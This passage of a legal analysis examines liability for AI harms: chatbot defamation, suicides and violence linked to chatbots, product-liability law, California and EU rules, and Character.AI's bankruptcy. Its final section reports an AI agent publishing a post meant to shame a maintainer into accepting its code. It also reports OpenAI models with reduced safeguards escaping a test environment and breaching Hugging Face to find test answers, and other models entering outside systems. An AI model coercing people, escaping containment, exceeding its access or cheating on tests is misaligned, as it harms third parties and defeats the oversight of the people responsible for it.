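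*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. The theory's practical advantage is that a German claimant who wants an order to stop does not have to prove fault. The publisher obtained its order about four months after the first search, while Wolf River has waited since March 2025. But the comparison makes German law look slightly more favorable to claimants than it is, because Wolf River wants compensation, and a German claimant seeking damages would normally have to prove intent or negligence too. The order covers only specific accusations, so a new falsehood about the publisher might require another application.

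Google said in June that it would appeal (Foo, *Google to challenge German ruling*, 2026), but no decision had been reported by early December. Other German courts may not agree with the Munich court. A Berlin court ruled on AI-generated search results days later (Grünecker, *AI Search Engines Before German Courts*, 2026), and the law firm SKW Schwarz says the two courts took different approaches.

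### Why Section 230 probably does not help

American companies have a defence in Section 230 that did not exist in Munich, but they have been reluctant to use it. Google did not include it among the three reasons it gave Judge Adams to dismiss Starbuck's suit, and it was not one of the grounds on which OpenAI won against Walters. No US appeals court has decided how Section 230 applies to chatbot text.

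To use Section 230 against Walters, OpenAI would have had to identify another author of the embezzlement claim. Riehl had asked for an accurate summary, and the Foundation's complaint did not mention embezzlement by Walters, so the accusation originated with ChatGPT. Keene similarly alleges that an Overview cited Wikipedia for the claim that he had received a life sentence, although the Wikipedia article did not say so.

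The defence is stronger when the software repeats an existing lie. Suppose a blogger falsely calls a dentist a fraud, and an AI Overview accurately reports the accusation with a link. Google could argue that it did not materially contribute to what makes the text defamatory, because the blogger supplied that. If the blogger had instead accused the dentist's landlord and the Overview mistakenly named the dentist, Google could not attribute the accusation to another author. A company would also have a decent argument if a user told its chatbot to write a story calling the dentist a fraud, since the user would have supplied the lie.

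### Whether the law needs a human author

Some legal scholars think existing defamation law can handle these cases. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) uses language models and defamation as an example of how general tort rules can govern new technology without special statutes. In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), the law professor Eugene Volokh argued in more detail that companies can be liable for what their models generate. He wrote that a general warning about errors should not excuse them, just as a newspaper could not escape liability by printing a notice that some of its stories might be false. In his view, a company that keeps generating a specific falsehood after learning of it can have actual malice, and a private victim can argue that the company designed the software negligently.

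The English case *Hulton v. Jones* (1910) supports the idea that a publisher can be liable for an accusation nobody intended. In 1908 a newspaper published a comic sketch about a churchwarden named Artemus Jones who was seen in France with a woman who was not his wife. The newspaper said that it had made up the name. A real barrister of that name sued, and witnesses testified that they had thought the story was about him. He won damages, and the House of Lords upheld the award. The newspaper's invented story happened to fit a real man, which is quite close to what happens when a chatbot hallucinates.

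Jones would find it harder to win in the United States today because the Supreme Court added fault requirements to defamation law in 1964 and 1974. The strongest reply to Dickinson and Volokh is that these requirements may leave ordinary victims without a remedy, even though the rest of defamation law fits their cases.

A landlord might ask a chatbot about a woman applying to rent a flat. If the chatbot falsely replies that a previous landlord evicted her for theft, and he rejects her, she will probably never learn why. She cannot notify the company that runs the chatbot about a statement she has not seen, and the company has no reason to suspect that the statement is false. A newspaper article would have been public, so a friend might have shown it to her.

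If the landlord does tell her and give her a copy of the conversation, she can prove publication and perhaps a financial loss. She still has to prove negligence, and under Cason's approach the company could defend itself by pointing to its warnings and its position in the industry. She would need a technical expert to respond, and the expert's fees could easily exceed what she lost by being refused the flat.

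Volokh's approach therefore works best for people like Starbuck and Keene, who know what the software has generated about them and have lawyers to send notices. Most private victims depend on courts taking negligent design seriously. (The position is different again when an AI agent publishes an accusation without anyone having asked it a question.)

A legislature could not simply make AI companies strictly liable for false accusations, because *Gertz* forbids liability without fault. A state could argue that the rule exists to protect human speakers from being frightened into silence and should not apply to text that no human wrote. The Munich judges' remark about opinions without conviction supports this argument. But strict liability might lead companies to block all answers about living people, depriving readers of even accurate ones about a politician's criminal record. A narrower statute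 could require companies to keep records of what their chatbots say about named people, correct falsehoods when notified, and help victims find out who received them. This would not help the woman who was refused the flat unless someone told her that a chatbot was involved.

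## Chatbots and suicide: is software a product?

In April 2023, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented characters. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Her case became an early test of whether a chatbot is a "product" in the same sense as a car or a water heater.

### Encouraging suicide is a human crime

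California, like many American states, makes it a felony to deliberately encourage another person's suicide. In England and Wales, the Suicide Act 1961 punishes acts that are capable of encouraging suicide and intended to do so. Prosecutors have also used manslaughter law. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the conviction of Michelle Carter, who as a teenager had pressed her boyfriend by phone and text message to go through with his suicide.

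These offences assume an offender who understood the words and chose to send them. Elizabeth Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) against OpenAI opens with a remark about a university shooting by James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general: "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". Because ChatGPT is not a person, prosecutors would need to find somebody at the company with the required mental state, a difficulty they share with people defamed by chatbots.

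Even people accused of encouraging a suicide sometimes have a free-speech defence. In 2014 Minnesota's highest court struck down the parts of a state law that banned advising or encouraging suicide, but kept the ban on assisting it. Some other states still criminalise telling someone to end their life, as the law professor Mary Anne Franks notes in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

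### Why product liability left out software

Strict product liability looked more promising to families because they would not have to prove the company's mental state, but it applies only to products. The American Law Institute's current summary of the law defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". The definition also covers a few other things, such as electricity, when people buy and use them in a similar way.

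Some legislatures wrote the same idea into statutes. Tennessee defines a product as "any tangible object or goods produced". Ohio defines one as "any object, substance, mixture, or raw material that constitutes tangible personal property". A lawyer in Tennessee could argue that "tangible" describes only the object and that software counts as goods. Ohio's wording leaves less room for that argument, so a mother there with Garcia's evidence would probably lose a strict liability claim, although she could still sue for negligence.

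For decades the exclusion of software caused few complaints. When a program failed, its user usually lost money or data, and product liability generally does not compensate purely financial losses. Judges also worried about treating ideas as products. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit by two mushroom hunters who had relied on a published guide and become so ill that they needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It contrasted the guide with flight charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them like a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product.

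Families who blamed deaths on *Dungeons & Dragons* and violent video games also sued the games' makers, and lost for much the same reason as the mushroom hunters. A chatbot is hard to classify because it resembles the flight chart in being a working tool, made of software, and the book in that its entire output is words.

### What Garcia claimed

Garcia sued Character Technologies (the app's maker), its two founders and Google. The defendants asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case, so Judge Anne Conway's order of 21 May 2025, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, takes Garcia's account as true.

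According to that account, Sewell became addicted to the app within months. He talked mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, some of which engaged in sexual role-play with him, and also to one presented as a licensed therapist. He withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. A real therapist, who did not know about the app, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. Sewell exchanged messages with one of the characters shortly before his death.

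| Claim | Basis | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | The app's design was defective | Survived, for the design only |
| Failure to warn | Garcia would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers | Survived |
| Negligence | The company released an app that it knew was risky | Survived |
| Negligence *per se* (breaking a law meant to protect people like the victim) | A Florida statute bans simulating sexual activity online for a child under 16 | Survived |
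| Deceptive trade practices | Characters insisted that they were real people | Survived |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The conduct was outrageous | Dismissed |

The negligence ruling removed an obstacle that often defeats suits over suicide. In Florida, a defendant ordinarily has no duty to prevent someone from harming themselves unless it has custody of them, as a hospital does. Garcia's lawyers argued that controlling the app was similar to having custody, and Conway found no authority for that. But Florida also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, if they can control that risk. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the risks when they released the app, and Conway found that allegation sufficient.

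### The app and the ideas expressed in it

Florida's courts have never defined "product" exhaustively, so Conway had more freedom than a judge in Ohio. She relied partly on a Florida case about the ride-hailing company Lyft. The claimant had been hit by a Lyft driver and said the app had distracted the driver. The trial judge treated the app as a product because the complaint was about how the app worked rather than any idea in it.

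Conway divided Garcia's complaint in the same way. She treated the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide as content, and the company's failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems, the characters' human mannerisms and the inability to exclude indecent material as design. She held that Character.AI is a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app". She added that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

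The distinction between design and content works best for age checks, which a company can add without changing any conversation. It works badly for mannerisms, such as the stammering and "Uhm" that Garcia alleged characters used to seem human, because these are both design choices and part of the text. On a social network, the company designs the feed and other people write the posts. With a chatbot, the company's design produces the words, so a defendant can describe nearly any design claim as a complaint about content, and a claimant can do the reverse.

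The clearest design claims may also be the hardest to connect to the death. Until August 2024 the app was rated for ages 12 and over, and Sewell was 14, so an age check would have made a difference only if the company had also barred teenagers or given them a safer version.

Commentators nevertheless treated the ruling as a significant change, as in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The ruling does not bind other judges, and it allowed Garcia to continue without deciding whether the app was defective.

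### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

Character Technologies relied mainly on the First Amendment. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) reproduces its argument that courts had dismissed earlier suits blaming songs, films and video games for suicides, and that a chatbot deserved the same protection. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. But the company first had to show that the app's output was speech, and she thought it had offered analogies without explaining why they applied.

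Conway drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about social networks. Barrett asked whether any human has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool decides what counts as hateful. She contrasted this with an algorithm that merely carries out the owners' decision to exclude a message. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the AI tool's decisions. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, which left the company free to raise the issue again with more evidence.

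*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls this "only a cursory analysis". AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot output, and that this would probably defeat most tort claims unless the claimant could meet the demanding test for incitement to violence. The critics seem right that readers still have an interest in a text when software wrote it. A court could accept that and still let a family sue over a missing age check, because the duty to check ages does not depend on the chatbot's output.

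Section 230 played little part in this litigation. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) notes that many chatbot suits use legal theories that do not depend on it.

### Google and the settlement

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. The founders had worked on chatbots at Google and left to start the company after Google declined to release their system in 2021 on safety grounds. Google later supplied the company with specialised computing, and in August 2024 it rehired the founders in a licensing deal worth $2.7 billion. Conway held that Google could be liable as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that Google's technology was built into the app. Conway also held that Google could be liable for aiding the company, since its own researchers had reported the dangers.

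Conway dismissed Garcia's case in January 2026, before any appeals court had reviewed it. On 6 January, the parties to a similar suit in Texas announced a settlement that they expected to resolve related cases, according to Mealey's *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit* (2026). OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* reports five settled cases in four states, with confidential terms.

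### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the suits that followed

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but that ChatGPT never ended the conversations. Unlike Character.AI, ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, and Adam had first used it for schoolwork.

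More families sued that autumn. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) put the California suits under one judge. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes the first eight. Five concerned deaths, and only two of those who died were minors. The oldest was 48, so laws that protect only children would leave out many of these families. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

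By early December, no ruling had been publicly reported on whether ChatGPT is a product, and the name of the proceeding does not settle the question. If the judge decides that it is a product, California law will help the families considerably, because once a claimant shows that a product's design helped cause an injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. OpenAI would then have to explain why letting a flagged conversation continue was worth the danger.

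### Causation and the user's conduct

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that broke the chain of causation between a defendant's wrong and the death. Most now make exceptions, such as when the suicide was foreseeable, but the family must still show that the death would probably not have happened without the defect. AEI says this has to be decided case by case because many factors influence a suicide.

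OpenAI used the argument in its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit. It said that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. It also blamed his "misuse" of the product, because the terms of use prohibited anyone under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and any user from bypassing its safety measures.

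A teenager's history of suicidal thoughts is a serious argument for the defense, because a jury may find it impossible to say whether he would have survived without the chatbot. The chat records make that question a little easier to answer than usual, because they show what he wrote and the replies he read.

The argument about terms of use is weaker. Manufacturers must generally design for foreseeable misuse, and OpenAI could easily foresee that teenagers would use ChatGPT without asking their parents. The hundred referrals could help either side, because they show that OpenAI tried to protect users but also that the software repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation. If the jury blames both sides, it can reduce the damages instead of rejecting the claim.

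### Suits over violence

When a user injures somebody else, the company can also blame the user's crime. After a man killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, her estate sued OpenAI in state court and Emily Lyons brought a separate federal suit. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT was designed in a way that fed the man's delusions. On 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal case proceed. The law firm Hagens Berman lists this as the denial of a motion to dismiss, but Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* shows that the judge decided only that the case need not wait for the state one.

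On the same day, in another case, San Francisco judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account blocked until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The man's former girlfriend said that ChatGPT had fuelled his delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. Kahn could issue the order within days of her suit because an emergency order does not require a final decision about liability.

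Mall's suit concerns the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In a suit over that shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

That defence will be harder to use in the lawsuits over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The province alleges that OpenAI's staff flagged the shooter's conversations as dangerous and recommended telling the police, and that the company's leaders refused (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). Global News reported 37 claims in *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss in September (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

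If the province's account is true, particular people at OpenAI could have foreseen the shooting, but foreseeability does not automatically create a duty to act. In 1976 California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person, and it based this duty on the relationship between therapist and patient. OpenAI will argue that it has no such relationship with its hundreds of millions of users, and a court might worry that a broad duty would push companies to report harmless conversations to the police.

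### Suits by state governments

State attorneys general do not need to prove that a chatbot is a product. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for making unfounded claims that ChatGPT was safe. Florida had brought a similar suit in June. Because these claims concern what the company said about its software, they also avoid most of the argument over whether the software's output is speech. But winning a deception claim would not establish that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

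### California's companion chatbot law

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, imposes duties directly on chatbot operators that apply whether or not software is a product. It covers "companion chatbots", AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. An operator may not offer one without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users at risk to a crisis service. If a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human, the operator must disclose that it is not.

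If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. The operator must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

The word "knows" weakens the protection for children. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended conversations to minors in November 2025, but the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) alleged in a suit against the company that the restriction applied only to users who said they were under 18. A 14-year-old who claims to be 20 might receive neither the restriction nor California's reminders. The suicide protocol covers users of all ages.

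A 13-year-old girl's suit against Google, filed on 4 November, includes a claim under the new law. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), from the lawyers who brought it, says that she used Google's AI Mode on a school laptop, and that over several months it diagnosed her with psychological disorders and helped her to plan her suicide. Google will probably answer that a feature of its search engine is not a companion. The statute excludes some business and research tools, but its main test is what the system is capable of, and Emma's lawyers say that she was exchanging thousands of messages a month. (California also passed AB 316, which stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.)

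### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would classify AI systems as products under federal law. Victims could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express warranty or a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous. State and federal attorneys general could sue too. A business that deploys someone else's system could be liable if it substantially modified or deliberately misused it.

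The bill would matter most in states like Ohio, whose definition of a product excludes software. It could not settle the First Amendment argument, and families would still have to prove causation. Like the NO FAKES bill, it will lapse unless Congress passes it by January 2027.

### The European Union's two directives

The European Union's original product liability rules date from 1985 and cover "movables" and electricity, but it was doubtful whether they also covered software. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours when the writer had meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, much as the American judges had ruled on the mushroom guide.

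The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly counts software as a product, however it is supplied, and its preamble mentions AI systems. Compensation covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can also presume it, provided the claimant shows that it is likely.

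These presumptions would help a family that cannot afford to examine a language model. But the preamble also states that information is not a product, so European courts will face Conway's problem of separating a chatbot from its words. A company could argue that dangerous advice is only information, like the newspaper column. The family could reply that a system that keeps giving such advice to a distressed teenager is malfunctioning software.

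Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Germany's justice ministry published its draft in September 2025. People cannot normally enforce a directive against a private company, so a victim in a country that misses the deadline will have to rely on the old law until the legislature acts. The new rules apply only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which may exclude existing chatbots unless their makers substantially modify them.

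The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, courts could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output. This might have helped claimants whose losses product liability does not cover, such as the Munich publisher if it ever seeks damages for its lost reputation. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so those claimants still depend on each country's ordinary fault rules.

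### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its business, unlike the liquidation that Lovo chose. The company blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company owed more than $50 million and that Disney had made an opening bid of $20 million for its assets. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, but the court still had to approve the sale.

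As in Lovo's case, the bankruptcy filing halts private suits against the company, and a family with an unresolved claim must normally submit it to the bankruptcy court by a deadline. Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid first, and injured people share what is left with suppliers and other ordinary creditors. The sale price alone would not cover the debts, so a family that proves everything Garcia alleged might collect only part of its damages. Families who settled in January could be in the same position if the company still owed them money in October.

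The buyer will probably not be liable for past injuries, because bankruptcy courts usually allow companies to sell their assets free of old claims. People who have not yet sued are at particular risk. The parents of a child harmed in 2025 may not connect the harm with the app, or hear of the deadline, until the money is gone.

New claimants may still be able to sue Google. A bankruptcy filing does not normally protect other defendants, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in the bankruptcy of Purdue Pharma, the painkiller maker, that a reorganisation plan cannot release those defendants from claims without the claimants' consent. Conway's ruling on Google's role may therefore be more useful to new claimants than her ruling on the app. They would have to persuade another judge to follow it and then prove that Google's technology was part of the defect.

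State enforcement suits like Kentucky's can generally continue during a bankruptcy, although a state cannot simply collect a money judgment ahead of other creditors. On 14 October a group of attorneys general told the court that any sale had to address child safety and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company says the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. That protects children's privacy, but the conversations are also the main evidence of what happened to them. A family that plans to sue should ask the court to preserve its child's records before the company disposes of them.

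## Harm done by AI agents that nobody instructed

On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied for the reduction, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

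Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

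The argument would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been a person, because companies are normally liable for what their staff tell customers. The case was also easy because Air Canada had put the chatbot there to answer questions and owed Moffatt, as a customer, a duty of care. Rivers could decide it without knowing how the software worked, which Air Canada did not tell him. AI agents can produce harder cases because they can harm strangers through actions that nobody requested.

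### The post about Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a free charting library for Python. Willison (2026) reports that Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission. PC Gamer reports that the task was open only to human contributors. The agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and "gatekeeping". 404 Media quotes its complaint that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors".

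Shambaugh's own account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on The Shamblog, describes the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. Longterm Wiki's summary, also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reports that the operator described a minimally supervised system that used models from several companies. Jonas' Corner, a personal blog, says the operator never ordered an attack but had given the agent an aggressive personality. The claim that no human wrote or approved the post rests largely on the operator's word.

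Shambaugh would have had trouble suing anyone. Defamation requires a false statement of fact, and "gatekeeping" is mostly an opinion about a decision he really made. He would have had a much better claim if the agent had invented a criminal conviction, but he would still have had to identify the operator, perhaps through a court order for the hosting service's account records. He could then have argued that the operator was careless to let an unsupervised agent publish things about real people. To sue a model's developer, he would have had to show which company's model had written the post. Section 230 would probably have protected the hosting service.

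A criminal charge looks even less likely, because harassment and extortion offences generally require intent, and the operator may not have known Shambaugh existed until the post was online.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's internal systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company had reported the break-in to law enforcement but did not yet know whose system was responsible.

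Five days later OpenAI said that the intruders were its own models. According to OpenAI (2026), it had been testing how well they could hack, with some of their usual restraints turned off, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. The models got out of that environment and into Hugging Face's systems, looking for the test's answers. OpenAI staff later told a security conference that the AI had acted in a way the company "did not intend", Fortune (2026) reports. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

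Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three other organisations. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) note in *AI Gone Rogue*, an analysis for the law firm Ballard Spahr, that two of the three had not noticed. A victim that has not noticed an intrusion cannot sue unless the company responsible discloses it.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He asked OpenAI to publish records of what the agents did and to provide $100 million in computing power for cyber defence. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* points out that neither request was a lawsuit. In CBS News' *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"*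 (2026), he compared the agents to a leaking dishwasher and blamed engineers' mistakes, but said that cyberattacks by agents must stay illegal and that the companies creating the agents should be accountable. By early December nobody had publicly reported a criminal charge over the intrusion.

### Computer-crime law and intent

If a person had done what the models did, prosecutors would have had a strong case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking law that Amazon used against Perplexity. In that dispute, the Ninth Circuit held that the agent's user had accessed Amazon's computers. OpenAI both made and used its agents, so by the same reasoning OpenAI accessed Hugging Face. But the access must also be intentional, and OpenAI's staff had apparently meant the models to stay inside the test environment. Cohen and colleagues say no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an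 AI system causes an intrusion.

They suggest that prosecutors could use a provision on recklessness, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards. That provision applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. Recklessness is enough only for the damage, so prosecutors would still have to prove that the access was intentional.

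The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite have the same limit, because they involve people or companies that meant to reach the machines they affected, whereas OpenAI did not mean to reach Hugging Face. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers and damaged them. Morris had not wanted the damage, but he had written the program to enter other people's computers. In a 2021 civil case, Porsche had deliberately sent a customer's car a software update that had unintended effects.

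A prosecutor would do better to look for evidence of what particular people at OpenAI knew. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. Missing a sign is carelessness, but an engineer who saw agents entering a stranger's computers and left them running would be much closer to intending the next intrusion.

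In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. An executive order can change which cases prosecutors pursue, but they must still prove every element of the crime. A private suit under the hacking law depends on a violation too, so Hugging Face would have the same difficulty proving intent. The law also expressly bars suits for negligently designed software.

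British law has a similar gap. HSF Kramer (2026) explains that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires "intent to secure access" to a program or data. Mishcon de Reya asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause such harm should be an offence. That offence would target a choice that people made, such as running a hacking test without adequate isolation. Its drafters would have to avoid deterring companies from testing for dangerous abilities at all.

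### The employer's liability

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on a test, Hugging Face could have argued that OpenAI was liable as the employer, even if OpenAI had not been careless. That argument fails for the models, because software cannot commit a tort. The American Law Institute's summary of agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

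In 2024, a federal judge in California allowed a claim that Workday, whose software screens job applicants, had acted as an agent of the employers that used the software. The alleged agent was the company, not its software.

Courts could still extend the employer's rule by analogy, since judges developed most of it. The best argument is that a company should not escape liability by giving a job to software instead of a person. Employers are usually not liable when an employee goes off to do something purely personal, which often defeats such claims, but they can be liable when the employee does the assigned job by a forbidden method. By OpenAI's account, its models were doing their assigned job, so the analogy might help Hugging Face on this point.

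### Negligence and product liability

Negligence requires no intent, but the harm must have been foreseeable. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, argue that an agent's autonomy can shield the people behind it by obscuring what they intended and what they could have foreseen. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The copyright holders cannot sue the agents, and the user can say the request was innocent.

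This defence probably protects defendants less than that example suggests, because courts generally ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), who are promoting their own system for registering agents, argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that published incidents have already made this kind of harm foreseeable. The argument is strong against OpenAI, which was testing its models' ability to hack when they hacked someone. It is weaker against the operator of MJ Rathbun, because few people in early 2026 would have expected a coding agent to attack a volunteer over a rejected contribution. It is stronger against anyone who runs a similar agent now.

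Hugging Face would have more trouble with the type of loss it suffered. American negligence law rarely compensates strangers for purely financial losses. In 2019 California's highest court applied this rule against businesses that had lost income after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Much of Hugging Face's loss was presumably the cost of investigating and rebuilding, although it could argue that the intruders had damaged its property. Moffatt also lost only money, but he claimed negligent misrepresentation, which is an exception for people who reasonably rely on information from someone who owes them a duty of care.

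Product liability fits neither incident. Even if software counts as a product, strict product liability applies to commercial sellers, and OpenAI describes the more capable of its models as an "internal-only research prototype". The European Union's new directive covers only products placed on the market and compensates only individuals. A developer therefore faces its strictest liability after release, but the intrusion happened during testing. Shambaugh's injury was to his reputation, which product liability does not normally cover.

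### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, avoided most of these problems by suing OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. Neither claim requires proof that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it controlled its tests. According to Xinhua, the complaint says OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents but admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times.

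The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them, and pay up to $2,500 per violation. The order to change its practices would matter far more to the company than the penalties. If 80 incidents each counted as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities being sued, the penalties would total only $400,000, though a court might count misleading statements separately.

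*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge identified by "every major AI lab". That reply could help OpenAI if the court compares it with its competitors, as the judge in *Walters* did. But it could also hurt OpenAI, because a problem that every lab knows about is foreseeable.

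### What AB 316 changes

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously, as Air Canada seemed to argue. The rule is part of the state's civil code and does not help prosecutors.

The claimant must still prove every element of the tort they allege, such as negligence. AB 316 also still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. OpenAI could not argue to a Californian jury that it was not liable because its models had acted on their own, but it could argue that nobody could have predicted how they would get out. Both arguments rely on much the same facts, so the law may affect how lawyers argue their cases more often than it affects the outcome.

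It does prevent an operator in California who left an agent unsupervised from using the lack of supervision as a defence, a point that mattered in the Shambaugh case. A claimant could use the lack of supervision as evidence of carelessness.

### How mock jurors divide the blame

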